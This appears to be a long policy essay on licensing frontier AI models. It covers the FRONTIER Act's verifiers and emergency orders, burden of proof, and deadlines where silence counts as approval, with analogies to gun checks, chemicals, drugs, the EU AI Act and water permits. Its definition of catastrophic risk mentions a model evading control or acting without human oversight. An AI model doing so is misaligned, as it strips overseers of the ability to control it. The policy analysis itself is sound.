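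The largest developers, with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would have to hire a verifier licensed by the Commerce Department. The verifier would get unredacted records and access to staff, and would report at least every six months. It would judge whether the developer's precautions are good enough that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The bill defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or doing over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model helping with a weapon, committing a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

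Verifiers could not veto a release. The developer would have 14 days to respond to recommendations, and the bill would fine it for failing to respond but not for ignoring the advice, although regulations could be stricter. The developer would also choose its own verifier, which would give verifiers a commercial reason to be lenient. However, a verifier would lose its licence if models it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it had spotted the problem and recommended an adequate fix.

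A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer it to the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary could then restrict or suspend the model, even one that the developer uses only internally. The timetable would be:

- **Day 0:** the Secretary issues a provisional order, normally after giving the developer a chance to fix the problem
- **By day 10:** the developer can ask for a hearing
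- **Within 30 days of that request:** the Secretary decides, and has to show that "adequate evidence" supports the order
- **By day 45:** the provisional order lapses unless the Secretary has replaced it with a final one
- **90 days after the final order:** this lapses too, unless the Secretary makes a new finding on the current facts.

The restriction would expire unless the government kept justifying it. The Secretary would also have to give written reasons and publish final orders, with redactions. These are large improvements on what happened in June. But the Secretary could appoint the hearing officer, and courts could hear only constitutional challenges to the provisional order until a final order replaced it. The June controls lasted 18 days. Under this bill, Anthropic would have had a right to see the evidence and could have had a hearing, but the ban might well have ended before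 the company reached a judge.

In court, the burden would shift to the developer. A judge could set aside a final order only if it was arbitrary, an abuse of discretion or otherwise unlawful, so in practice the developer would have to show that the Secretary's decision was unreasonable, not just wrong.

The bill would also make this procedure the only way for the federal government, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, apparently in direct response to the events of June. A future administration might still avoid the procedure by arguing that an export control rested on a different ground, such as the "diversion risks" in Lutnick's letter. The Center for American Progress wants disclosure and judicial review to apply whatever authority the government uses, which would close this gap. It described the FRONTIER Act and another recent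 bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, as early attempts to address the problem.

Anthropic's own draft would put the court first. Politico published the confidential text on 16 October. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), the government could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and evaluators would need no licence. Safety advocates called it weaker than the FRONTIER Act. It would also override some state laws, in wording that Anthropic admitted was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite. (The FRONTIER Act would override some too, and seems to rule out a state permit for frontier models based on catastrophic risk.)

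A judge can resist political pressure more easily than a cabinet secretary can, so requiring the government to persuade a judge would make it harder to punish a disfavoured company. The requirement would also delay action. Although courts can issue emergency orders within days, the government would first have to gather technical and perhaps classified evidence, and customers would keep using the model in the meantime.

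| | Who decides | On what standard | Who has to prove the case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice in 2026 | Commerce and White House officials | Unpublished | In effect, the developer |
| S. 2938 | The Energy Department runs the tests | Participation, with no pass mark | The developer, but only that it has complied |
| FRONTIER Act, routine checks | A licensed verifier, which can't block a release | Benefits outweigh catastrophic risk | Nobody, since no approval is at stake |
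| FRONTIER Act, emergency order | The Commerce Secretary | Imminent catastrophic risk | The Secretary at the hearing, then the developer in court |
| Anthropic's leaked draft | A court | Imminent catastrophic risk | The government |

The burden of proof matters most when the evidence is uncertain, as it usually will be for a new model. Suppose that, after all testing, there is a 30% chance that a model could help an amateur shut down a power grid. The developer would fail if it had to prove the model safe, and the government would fail if it had to prove that the model probably could do this. But if the government only had to prove a material risk, 30% might easily be enough.

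The wording of the standard could matter as much as who has to meet it. The FRONTIER Act defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one. On a literal reading, the risk has to exist now, but the disaster could be years away. A court might read "imminent" more strictly. If it didn't, the Secretary would have a broader power than the word suggests.

### Legal limits on an approval system

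An agency needs authority from Congress before it can require a permit. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court required clear authorization from Congress for agency decisions of great economic and political significance. In *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), it told courts to interpret statutes for themselves instead of deferring to an agency's reading. A general licensing system for AI built on export-control law would be open to challenge under both rulings, though judges often give the government more room on national security. Thorlin argues in *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* (2026) that the Court's decisions have left only a narrow path for federal rules on open-weight models.

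The First Amendment could impose stricter limits. If publishing a model's weights counts as speech, a permit requirement is a prior restraint, a ban on speaking without official permission. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case, the Supreme Court held that the censor must act quickly, go to court itself and bear the burden of proof. In *Shuttlesworth v. Birmingham* (1969), which concerned a march permit, the Court held that permit laws must give officials "narrow, objective, and definite standards". If that test applied, an unpublished framework would almost certainly fail it. Anthropic's draft comes closest to the *Freedman* procedure because the government would have to start the court case.

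In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a federal appeals panel ruled that requiring a license to export encryption source code was a prior restraint on speech. The full court withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules and the court never decided the question. Model weights arguably have a weaker claim to protection than source code, since programmers read source code to exchange ideas and nobody can read billions of numbers that way. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers the question open and recommends building First Amendment protections into any licensing system regardless. That seems prudent, because clear standards and prompt court review would be useful even if weights turned out not to be speech.

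A developer's constitutional right to due process depends partly on how Congress designs the permit. If the law entitles a developer to approval once it meets a fixed list of requirements, the government would normally owe it notice and a hearing before refusing. If officials can refuse for any reason they find persuasive, the developer may have no entitlement for due process to protect. Anthropic's position in June was probably stronger than that of a company seeking a first approval, because it already had a lawful product on the market and paying customers.

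## Deadlines after which silence counts as approval

A permit law can require an official to decide within 30 days, but some decisions will still be late, so the law also needs a rule for missed deadlines. Under deemed approval, the applicant can go ahead as if the official had approved the application. The European Union uses this rule for some real-world tests of AI, and OpenAI has proposed a similar rule for frontier models in the United States.

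### What can follow a missed deadline

The law can also treat silence as a refusal, which gives the applicant a decision to appeal. People in Santa Clara County whose gun permit applications were left undecided never had a decision to appeal. France treated silence as a refusal by default until 2014, when it made approval after two months of silence the default, with many exceptions.

Another option is to let the applicant sue over the delay. US federal courts can order an agency to make a decision it has unreasonably delayed, but they normally don't order it to approve the application, and the lawsuit may take longer than the review would have.

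A fee refund is a simpler but weaker remedy for a missed deadline. If the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) is late in reviewing a new chemical and the maker didn't cause the delay, the agency has to refund the fee, usually $37,000 for a large company, and still finish the review. A company that expects millions in sales would presumably rather have a timely decision than a refund.

A missed deadline may also have no effect. If the FDA is late in reviewing a medical device, the maker has to wait. The June 2026 executive order on frontier models also has no rule for a review that overruns its 30 days.

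The choice of what happens after a missed deadline mostly determines who bears the burden of an agency's delay. Deemed approval puts the risk on the public, while refusal and open-ended waiting burden applicants. Only a refund takes money directly from the agency, though this also has a drawback.

### When the clock starts, stops and restarts

Two agencies with the same 30-day limit can take very different amounts of time. In a hypothetical case, an office accepts an application as complete 20 days after the company files it. Twenty days later, a reviewer asks a question, and the company takes 25 days to answer.

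| Clock rule | Day on which the 30-day limit runs out |
|---|---|
| Starts on filing and never stops | 30 |
| Starts when the office accepts the file as complete | 50 |
| The same, but pauses while the company answers | 75 |
| The same, but the answer restarts the clock | 95 |

Agencies have good reasons for each of the later dates. They can't review an incomplete application, and an applicant shouldn't be able to use up the time by answering slowly. But an agency about to miss a deadline also has a reason to find something missing. California's Permit Streamlining Act addresses this for building projects with a second deadline. If a city doesn't tell the developer within 30 days whether the application is complete, the law treats it as complete and the time limit for a decision starts to run.

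Applicants may also agree to pause the deadline. The EPA often asks chemical companies to suspend the review period while they supply more data, and the companies have good reason to agree because the agency might otherwise decide against them. A review suspended this way can last a year without officially missing its deadline.

The most extreme case of restarting a deadline comes from the Clean Water Act. A state has up to one year to decide whether a project that needs a federal licence, such as a dam, will meet its water standards. If it doesn't act in that time, it loses its power to object. For more than a decade, PacifiCorp, which owned dams on the Klamath River, agreed with California and Oregon to withdraw and resubmit the same request each year, which restarted the deadline. In *Hoopa Valley Tribe v. FERC* (2019), a federal appeals court ruled that the states had lost that power.

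Developers change AI systems so often that it is hard to decide when the clock should restart. If a developer retrains a model on day 25 of a 30-day review, officials have spent most of their time on a version that nobody will use. Unless the clock restarts, they have five days to review the new version before their silence counts as approval. But if every change restarted the clock, it might never run out, so the law would have to say how large a change must be to restart it, as California does for robotaxis.

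### Twelve applications and time for eight

In this invented example, an office receives 12 applications at the start of each quarter and has enough staff to review eight by the deadline at the end of the quarter. The table shows what happens to the other four.

| If the office is late, the law provides for | The other 4 in the first quarter | After a year |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | Go ahead without a review | 16 unreviewed systems in use, no backlog |
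| Refusal | Have to apply again or give up | Up to 16 applicants still without a review |
| A right to sue | Wait, unless a court moves them up the queue | 16 in the backlog |
| A fee refund | Wait, but get their money back | 16 in the backlog, and an office short of money |
| Nothing | Wait | 16 in the backlog |

Under any of these rules, the office still has time for only eight reviews. Deemed approval hides the shortage because no queue forms. If applicants wait instead, a company that files after one year faces a six-month backlog, and one that files after three years faces an 18-month backlog. A right to sue changes the order of reviews, probably in favour of companies with good lawyers, and the office has to take staff off reviews to defend the cases.

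If the office depends on its fees, the refund gives it a reason to leave late applications until last, which is the opposite of what the refund should encourage. If it takes the oldest applications first, it returns four fees in the first quarter. In the second, it spends half its time on the four late applications and finishes only four new ones by the deadline, so it returns eight fees. By the third quarter, it is working entirely on late applications and returns all 12 of the new fees.

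Deemed approval looks better if the office can choose which eight of the twelve applications to review. The inspectors in Gujarat were good at spotting factories likely to be extreme polluters, and a permit office with similar knowledge could let the four safest-looking applications be approved without review. If it reviews applications in the order they arrive, a third of the hazardous ones will probably get no review.

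Applicants can also make the shortage worse by filing at the same time. Suppose an office can review 32 applications a year and receives exactly that many. If all 32 arrive in January, it reviews eight by the end of March and the other 24 go ahead unreviewed, leaving the staff with nothing to review for the rest of the year. If applicants had to wait for a decision, the office would review all 32 by December. Applications could cluster without coordination, since AI developers often release competing models within days of each other.

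Very long files have a similar effect. If every applicant in the first example submits a file that takes twice as long to read, the office can review only four, and the other eight are approved without review. Padding an application therefore helps the applicant when a missed deadline means approval, although it would hurt them if they had to wait for a decision. AI has also made it easy to write a 5,000-page file. Reviewers can use AI to read it, but somebody still has to check the parts that matter.

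A law can reduce both problems by limiting the length of each application, or by extending the deadline automatically when more than a certain number arrive at once. The extension is safer if the law sets that number in advance, because an office that could decide for itself when it was too busy would be tempted to say so to get more time.

### Gun sales after three business days

The largest body of evidence on what is allowed through when a reviewer misses a deadline comes from American gun sales. A licensed dealer has to request a background check, usually from the FBI. More than 90% of checks produce an answer within minutes. If the FBI needs longer, the dealer may hand over the gun after the third business day unless a denial has arrived, according to the Justice Department. Some states make the buyer wait longer. Dealers can also choose to wait, and Walmart doesn't sell until the buyer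 has passed, according to Giffords, a gun-control group.

In April 2015, a man whose drug history barred him from having a gun bought one after the deadline for his background check passed without a decision. About two months later, he killed nine Black worshippers at a church in Charleston, South Carolina. The FBI said afterwards that its examiner had asked the wrong police department about an arrest that would have led to a denial. The check apparently never reached a result, so a limit of five or even ten days might not have stopped the sale.

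Checks that run late are much more likely to involve somebody who shouldn't have a gun. Everytown's *Close the Charleston Loophole*, from another gun-control group, analysed FBI data from 2015 to 2019 and gave these yearly averages:

- The FBI resolved 7,732,373 checks immediately and denied 1.3% of them.
- Another 284,386 took more than three business days.
- It resolved 76,693 of the late checks within 90 days. In 4,059 cases (5.3%), a barred buyer already had the gun, and the FBI asked federal agents to recover it.
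- It deleted the other 207,693 late checks without an answer.

Referrals to recover guns rose to more than 6,300 in 2020, a record year for gun sales, and were above 5,200 in 2021, according to the gun-rights site Bearing Arms (2023). There were at least 2,232 in 2025, according to Giffords.

*Delayed NICS Transfers & the Fallacy of the “Charleston Loophole”* (2021), from NSSF, the gun industry's trade association, argues that the problem is tiny, putting the 2,898 referrals in 2019 at 0.01% of all checks. That figure is a fair measure of how often gun sales go wrong. But the deadline matters only for late checks, and in 5.3% of those with a known outcome, someone barred from having a gun had received one.

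Nobody knows the outcome of the checks that the FBI deleted. If barred buyers completed purchases at the same rate in that group as in the checks the FBI finished, there would be another 11,000 illegal sales a year. This is a rough guess, because the two groups may differ. The FBI can't easily find out, since dealers don't have to report selling a gun after the deadline, according to ThinkProgress.

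The late checks tend to be the complicated ones. A conviction for a minor assault may bar someone from buying a gun if the victim was a spouse, but not if the victim was a stranger. The court record may not show the victim's relationship to the offender, so an FBI examiner has to call a local court and wait for an answer. From 2006 to 2015, nearly a third of denials for misdemeanour domestic violence took longer than three business days, according to a government audit that Giffords cites. Other federal agencies cause delays too. The Department of Homeland Security's inspector general found that the department's slow and incomplete replies to the FBI created a risk of wrongful sales (DHS OIG, 2022).

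So three days is too short to check some of the riskiest buyers, and mistakes can take weeks to discover. In one set of 2,519 illegal sales, the FBI took an average of 25 business days to find that it should have denied the buyer, who could have had the gun for about a month by then. Federal agents then have to retrieve the gun from someone who may be dangerous, which is considerably harder than blocking the sale.

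In 2022, Congress gave the FBI more time to check gun buyers under 21. The FBI now has to ask state juvenile-justice and mental-health offices and local police about each of these buyers. If a possible problem turns up within three business days, the FBI gets ten business days in total. By September 2024, the new checks had led to nearly 900 denials. The law added both new records to search and extra days, so it is unclear from this total how many denials depended on the extra time. The provision expires in September 2032 unless Congress renews it.

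Some states have gone further. Delaware gives the check 25 days, and Colorado, Florida, Oregon and Utah don't allow the sale until the check is complete. Requiring a complete check would have stopped the Charleston sale. But if Congress adopted that requirement nationally and nothing else changed, roughly 200,000 buyers a year could wait 90 days and get no answer because the FBI never finished their checks. Most of them would probably be entitled to a gun. In June 2026, a senior Justice Department official accused the Virginia State Police of violating gun buyers' constitutional rights through slow checks (Curtis, 2026, *AAG Harmeet Dhillon Puts the Virginia State Police on Notice*).

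A longer deadline would therefore help most if the FBI also got faster answers from courts and police. For AI, the equivalent would be to start the official's deadline only once an outside laboratory or security agency has delivered the results the official needs, and to set a separate deadline for the laboratory.

### New chemicals before and after 2016

The United States has tried both treating silence as approval and requiring explicit approval for new chemicals. Under the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, a company had to notify the EPA at least 90 days before it began making a new chemical. If the EPA did nothing in that time, the company could start. Congress had adopted almost the same rule for medical devices a few months earlier.

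In 2005, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that the EPA's reviews had led to some action to reduce risk for more than 3,500 of 32,000 new chemicals. But only about 15% of notices included any health or safety test data, because the law didn't require companies to test a chemical before submitting a notice. Reviewers often had to predict a chemical's effects from its structure or from similar substances.

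Silence was also hard to interpret. A customer who bought the chemical couldn't tell whether a chemist had looked at it and found no reason to worry, or whether nobody had found the time to look.

In June 2016, Congress changed the default by requiring the EPA to make a finding about every new chemical before production can start. The agency still has 90 days, which it can extend by up to 90 more, but if the review is late, the company has to keep waiting.

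The number of open cases rose from its usual level of about 300 to more than 600 in early 2017. The EPA announced that August that it had cleared the backlog, but the delays returned. In 2023, GAO found that the EPA had completed fewer than 10% of its reviews since 2017 within 90 days. In May 2025, the EPA said that its reviews of more than 500 new chemicals were past the legal deadline.

This looks a lot like the invented office. Before 2016, a shortage of reviewers meant that chemicals reached the market with little scrutiny, and afterward it produced a queue. The new default is only one cause of that queue. The 2016 law also made each review more demanding and gave the EPA much new work on existing chemicals, and GAO put much of the blame on poor workforce planning.

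It is harder to say whether the public is safer. The backlog figures don't show how many harmful chemicals the EPA has caught that it would have missed before. Delay can also be bad for health, because some new chemicals would replace more dangerous ones that are already on sale. (The same could happen with AI if a late review keeps a well-protected model off the market while customers go on using an older one with weaker safeguards.)

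Recent reforms have tried to speed up the reviews. In May 2025, the EPA announced it would assign more than 130 extra specialists to its backlogs of new chemicals and pesticides. In January 2026, House Republicans published a draft bill that would change the legal test for new chemicals, partly to make decisions faster. Extra staff would let the office do more reviews. A looser test would make each review quicker, but might make it less likely to find a problem.

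### Drugs approved just before the deadline

Officials may also hurry a decision to meet a deadline. The Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992 let the FDA charge drug companies fees, and in return the agency agreed to targets for acting on applications. The target was a year, later ten months, for most drugs and six months for priority drugs. If the agency misses a target, the drug isn't automatically approved, but the delay can embarrass the agency and make the next negotiation over fees harder.

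In *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (*New England Journal of Medicine*, 2008), Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn found that the FDA's approvals bunched in the weeks before the deadline. In the original results, drugs approved in the two months before the deadline had about 5.5 times the odds of a later safety withdrawal compared with drugs approved at other times, and about 4.4 times the odds of a later black-box warning, the FDA's most serious kind.

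These estimates were very imprecise because few drugs are withdrawn. The 95% confidence interval for withdrawals ran from 1.3 to 27.8, so the data were consistent with anything from a slight increase to a very large one.

FDA staff replied in the same journal that some of the data were wrong and disputed the conclusion. Carpenter and colleagues published a correction but stood by their main finding. Anyone quoting the original odds should include the correction. In 2012, Carpenter and different co-authors published a longer analysis, which again found more safety problems among drugs approved just before a deadline.

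Haste is a plausible explanation, but drugs approved just before the deadline may also have been riskier to begin with. A drug with an obvious benefit and clean trials may get approval early, while one with a worrying side effect keeps reviewers arguing until the last week. The second drug might then have more problems later even if the deadline had no effect on the decision. Gun checks show a similar pattern, since longer checks are more likely to involve a barred buyer whatever the deadline is.

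Even so, a cluster of approvals just before a deadline is a useful warning sign. A regulator of AI could publish how many days each review took. If many approvals come on day 29 of 30 and those systems later cause more trouble than others, somebody should check whether the reviewers are running out of time.

### The case for a deadline

An applicant who never gets a decision is no better off than one who is refused. This happened to people left waiting for gun permits from the sheriff's department in Los Angeles County. Even if a one-year review ends in approval, a start-up with nine months of cash could go bankrupt before it finishes.

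Officials have little reason to hurry without a deadline, because a harmful delay is much less visible than a harmful approval. An agency's reviews can therefore get longer without anyone deciding that longer reviews are better.

The drug deadlines seem to have done a lot of good by getting medicines to patients sooner. In a 2008 cost-benefit study, Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated that faster access under the 1992 law had saved 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, and that at most about 56,000 had been lost to drugs later withdrawn for safety reasons. The estimate of years saved depends on how much patients gained from getting each drug earlier. The law also paid for hundreds of extra reviewers, so the study is better evidence for deadlines with added funding than for deadlines alone.

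Since 2016, the EPA has had a 90-day limit and a refund rule, and it has usually missed the limit. Its record suggests that a deadline with weak consequences may have little effect. Deemed approval would put more pressure on an agency, but if the agency is late because it lacks staff, that pressure can produce only hurried reviews or unreviewed approvals.

Deemed approval is reasonable for a garden shed, where an inspector can order changes later and the worst outcome is limited, but it is a poor choice when the harm could be severe or hard to undo. Deepwater drilling had a strict 30-day review limit, but Congress didn't make silence count as approval.

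### Silence under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act has a deemed-approval rule for testing high-risk AI systems, such as programs that rank job applicants. Under Article 60, a developer that wants to test such a system on real people before selling it must send a test plan to the national authority that supervises the market. If the authority "has not provided an answer within 30 days", both the test and the plan count as approved under point 4(b).

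The one exception is that the developer needs an actual authorisation if a country's own law doesn't recognise tacit approval. A developer could therefore begin testing the same hiring program on day 31 in one country and still be waiting for authorisation on day 90 in another. A developer free to choose might well start in the first country.

The EU amended the Act through Regulation 2026/1744 of 8 July 2026, the Digital Omnibus on AI, according to Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The amendment kept the 30-day rule but widened the article, which had covered only the uses in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring, credit scoring and policing. The article now also covers AI in products, such as toys and lifts, that fall under the EU safety laws listed in Section A of Annex I.

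Approval by silence covers only a limited activity. A test can last six months, with one extension of up to six more. Participants normally have to give informed consent and can leave at any time. The developer has to ensure that the system's decisions can be "effectively reversed and disregarded", so an employer in the hiring test must be able to ignore the ranking. The developer must also report serious incidents and either fix the cause or stop the test. The authority can inspect without warning.

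These conditions make deemed approval much easier to defend than it would be for a permanent permit, but they have gaps. The developer can extend a test just by notifying the authority and explaining why it needs more time, so a test approved by silence can run for a year without any official agreeing to it. In law enforcement, the developer can test without participants' consent if asking for it would prevent the test. The test still must not harm participants, but an authority that hasn't read the plan will struggle to check this.

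Article 60 is also unclear about how the deadline works. It requires an "answer", not a decision, and doesn't specify whether a request for more information would be enough or when the 30 days start if the plan is incomplete. If a request counts as an answer, a busy authority can avoid deemed approval by sending one to everybody. If it doesn't, a developer could submit a vague plan and use up most of the 30 days by taking three weeks to reply to questions. National law or later EU rules may settle both points.

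The 2026 amendment to the EU AI Act added *Article 60a*, which lets each country decide whether to allow tests of AI in the riskier products in Section B of Annex I, including cars and aircraft. If a country allows them, the developer and the authority must agree on the plan. Article 60a keeps most of Article 60's protections but not the 30-day rule, so an authority's silence doesn't count as approval. It also omits the requirement that the system's decisions be reversible, presumably because nobody can reverse a car's decision to brake. The EU thus left out deemed approval where a person often can't undo the system's decisions.

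### OpenAI's proposal for CAISI

The best-known US deadline proposal for frontier models came from OpenAI, which would itself be subject to it. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2 June 2026) asks Congress to require an evaluation of the most capable models before public release. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests AI models, would carry out the evaluation. CAISI could recommend changes but couldn't approve or block a release. The developer would have to publish the findings and its response.

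OpenAI proposes that Congress set a time limit for CAISI but doesn't specify how long it should be. If CAISI missed the limit because of "bandwidth, hardware, personnel, or other constraints", the developer could release the model "without penalty".

CAISI would have no approval to give, so this isn't quite deemed approval. Even if it finished on time and found that a model could help someone make a biological weapon, the developer could go ahead. If CAISI missed the deadline, the public would have no findings to read, and the developer would have no advice to answer. OpenAI doesn't say whether CAISI should finish the evaluation after the release, as the EPA must with a late chemical review. Adding that duty would take little effort and be useful, since a developer can still change or withdraw a model that runs on its own servers.

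The phrase "other constraints" also needs to be clarified, because a developer that took two weeks to give CAISI proper access to its model might benefit from the delay it caused. The chemicals law addresses this problem by denying the refund to a company that holds up its own review.

Khan (2026), in a critique from the Institute for Security and Technology also titled *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, calls the deadline the crux of the plan. Khan argues that the rule "binds least when capacity is thinnest", because a model is released untested exactly when CAISI is overloaded. Khan accepts the value of not putting a single government censor between a company and its release, but points out that the proposal has no hard stop anywhere.

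OpenAI partly answers this objection by starting the requirement only once CAISI has enough expertise and staff, and by applying it only to the most capable systems. Khan counts roughly five frontier developers, so CAISI would have far fewer applicants than a system that checks millions of gun buyers. But CAISI might not keep that capacity after the law takes effect. Its budget could fall, its best testers could leave for higher pay at the companies they test, or four developers could all ask for an evaluation in the same month.

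Khan suggests that a missed deadline should bring a time-limited extension instead of permission to release. This would work well for the four simultaneous requests, because CAISI would catch up in the following weeks, but it wouldn't solve a permanent shortage of staff time. In the invented office that receives 12 applications a quarter and has time to review eight, one extra quarter would let staff review everything due in the first three quarters. From the fourth quarter on, four applications a quarter would again be approved without review, after waiting six months instead of three. An extension therefore has to come with enough money to clear the queue.

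Anthropic's own framework (2026), published the same month, sets out several ways to block unsafe models. In one, the government could provisionally block a model in an emergency, and the block would end after a set period unless a court upheld it. The developer would benefit here too if the court stayed silent, but only after an official had looked at the model and blocked it.

Congress could also let silence count as approval for only a limited release. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could, for example, offer the model on its own servers to 10,000 customers, with logging, but would need a completed evaluation before going further. The company would start earning money and learning from users, while a fault that CAISI hadn't yet found would reach far fewer people than in a full release. This wouldn't work for a model that customers can download, because the first 10,000 could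 pass it on to everyone else.

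## Permits that expire and permits that do not

An approval reflects what people knew about a system at the time, whether an official granted it or it took effect because the agency missed a deadline. Lawmakers must also decide when to require another review. They can set an end date or require a new review when the holder changes the product. Texas gives driverless vehicles a permit with no end date, while certificates under the EU AI Act last at most four or five years.

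### Who has to prove the case

A robotaxi company might have a crash record after four years that is slightly worse than the average driver's, but over so few miles that the difference could be bad luck. To revoke a permit that never expires, the regulator would have to start a case and show that the company no longer deserves it. The regulator would probably lose with this evidence. If the permit were about to expire, the company would have to show that it still deserves one, and the same evidence might not be enough.

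Expiry also works when nobody is paying attention, because the company has to come forward even if no one has complained.

Both advantages depend on the regulator making a real decision at each renewal. Someone who renews a driving licence online proves only that they can pay the fee. If Texas made robotaxi companies sign the same six statements again every year, it would get no new evidence about the driving.

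An end date also has drawbacks for the permit holder. A company might not build a charging depot for a service that could lose its permit next year. Epstein's complaint about the bargaining power of permit agencies also applies more strongly at renewal than at the first application, because by then the company has staff, vehicles and customers to lose.

### How much work renewal creates

The average number of renewals a year is the number of permits in force divided by the number of years each permit lasts. The table applies this to a hypothetical office with 120 AI permits in force, where each reviewer can complete ten renewals a year.

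| Permit lasts | Renewals a year | Reviewers needed | Average wait between a change and the next renewal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 120 | 12 | 6 months |
| 2 years | 60 | 6 | 1 year |
| 4 years | 30 | 3 | 2 years |
| No end date | 0 | 0 | No renewal |

Halving a permit's term halves the wait until the next review but doubles the staff needed to handle renewals. Even a one-year term is long for frontier models, which developers often replace within months.

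Renewals can also far exceed the average in some years. If all 120 companies got four-year permits in the law's first year, the three reviewers would have nothing to renew for three years and then 120 renewals at once, four times what they could handle. A regulator can avoid this by giving the first permits terms of different lengths.

### The terms AI permits carry now

The Texas authorization "does not expire", in the words of the Texas Legislature, and neither does a 510(k) clearance. Device makers must renew their FDA registration every year, but in doing so they report who they are and what they sell, not whether the products work.

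Article 44 of the EU AI Act limits how long certificates last, and the amendments of July 2026 kept those limits, according to the consolidated text from Osborne Clarke. A certificate can last up to five years for AI in the products covered by Annex I, such as toys and lifts, and up to four years for the uses in Annex III. The developer can ask for further periods of the same length, but only after a re-assessment, so the burden of proof is on the developer each time.

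But the four-year limit doesn't apply to most of the uses in Annex III, because their developers never need a certificate. Certificates come from notified bodies, which are testing organizations that governments have designated to check products. Under Article 43, developers of systems for hiring, credit scoring, policing and most other Annex III uses assess their own systems instead. They sign a declaration that the system complies and have to keep the declaration up to date "as appropriate", but it has no end date. The main exception is biometrics, such as face recognition, though even there a developer that fully applies the official standards can usually choose to assess its own system.

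The Act is too new for any certificate to have reached the end of a full term. When one does, a late re-assessment could be a serious problem, because Article 44 has no rule that keeps the old certificate in force in the meantime. American water permits have the opposite problem, because an old permit can stay in force long past its term while its renewal is pending.

### Discharge permits that outlive their end date

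In the United States, a factory or sewage works that discharges pollutants into a river needs a Clean Water Act permit, which lasts at most five years. The holder has to apply for renewal at least 180 days before the permit expires. If the application is complete but the agency hasn't decided in time, the old permit stays in force. The EPA calls this administrative continuance.

Once a permit holder applies for renewal, it can carry on under the old terms for as long as the agency takes to decide. This protects a factory from having to close because an official is slow, but it also removes much of the pressure that an end date is supposed to create. It is close to deemed approval, except that the agency can still refuse later.

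A federal AI permit would probably work the same way. The rule comes from section 558(c) of the Administrative Procedure Act, which covers federal licences for continuing activities in general. To make an AI permit end on its stated date, Congress would have to write a different rule.

The EPA counts a permit under NPDES, the discharge permit programme, as backlogged once it is more than 180 days past its end date without a replacement, according to EPA's *NPDES Permit Status Reports*. On 1 October 2024, 9,369 of the 42,608 individual permits that states had in force, or 22%, were backlogged, according to EPA's *FY 2024 End of Year NPDES Individual State-Issued Existing Permit Backlog* (2024). Permits have a five-year term, so states need to renew about 8,500 a year, and the backlog equalled about 13 months of normal work.

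The EPA has tracked the backlog of water discharge permits since 1999 and set a goal of keeping 90% of permits current. *Efforts to Manage Backlog of Water Discharge Permits* (EPA Office of Inspector General, 2005) found that the states and the agency had had "varying success". In 2024, the states were still below that goal, at 78%, not counting the first 180 days of lateness.

The differences between states suggest that the five-year term is workable with enough staff. Colorado had the largest backlog, at 82% of 365 permits. Indiana had three times as many permits, but only ten were backlogged. Water Education Colorado's *Thousands of permits designed to protect Colorado streams are expired* attributed Colorado's backlog to staff shortages and tight budgets in the state's water agency.

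A backlog is also hard to clear. Oregon agreed in a legal settlement to deal with 148 overdue permits and had finished 85 by June 2025, according to Oregon DEQ, the state's environment agency. But other permits kept falling due, and in December 2025 only 137 of the state's 310 individual permits were current, according to a later agency update.

A single late general permit can hold up thousands of permit holders. EPA's *FY 2025 End of Year NPDES State-Issued General Permit Covered Facility Backlog* (2025) lists 23 general permits in California as of 1 October 2025. Sixteen were backlogged, and they covered 99.4% of the facilities. The share was zero in Texas and 27% nationally. The count leaves out permits whose number of users is unknown or constantly changing.

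The federal government has also missed its own deadlines. The EPA's general permit for rainwater running off industrial sites expired on 28 February 2026 with no replacement, so the EPA continued it. Facilities that already had coverage kept it, but new ones couldn't get any, according to J. J. Keller's *EPA temporarily extends 2021 MSGP coverage*.

### What happens to old limits

A continued permit keeps its old limits. The factory can go on discharging the same amount of a pollutant even if scientists have since found that it is more dangerous than they thought. The permit may also have no limit for a pollutant that nobody worried about when the agency wrote it. One example in Colorado is PFAS, a group of long-lasting industrial chemicals. Marisa Lubeck of the EPA told The Colorado Sun (2025) that timely renewal helps permits reflect "the most recent scientific information".

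Besides catching bad permit holders, renewal lets regulators impose a stricter permit on a factory that has obeyed its old one perfectly for five years. The equivalent for AI would be a renewal that requires a developer to pass tests for dangers researchers discovered after the first approval.

Renewing a permit on time doesn't guarantee better limits, though. Many of the limits come from national standards for each industry, which the EPA has to review at least every five years. The Environmental Integrity Project (2024), a campaign group, found that the limits for almost two-thirds of these industries were 30 to 50 years old. According to Waterkeeper Alliance, one of the groups that sued, a federal appeals court has since ruled that the EPA unlawfully declined to update the standards for seven industries. An official can renew a refinery's permit on schedule and still keep a limit from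 the 1980s. A regulator that renews AI permits would likewise need to update the tests.

It is hard to tell how often regulators find a real problem with a discharge when they review a permit for renewal. The EPA's backlog tables show whether permits are on time, not how many the agency tightened or refused. A state that rushed out 300 unchanged permits would look better in the tables than one that carefully rewrote 200.

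### Medical device certificates in the EU

Medical devices in the EU show what can happen when certificates expire. Notified bodies certify most devices for up to five years at a time. In 2017, the EU adopted stricter rules, and makers needed new certificates for devices already on sale. There weren't enough reviewers to issue them before the old ones expired. The Council, which represents the EU's national governments, reports that shortages emerged and that makers withdrew some critical devices.

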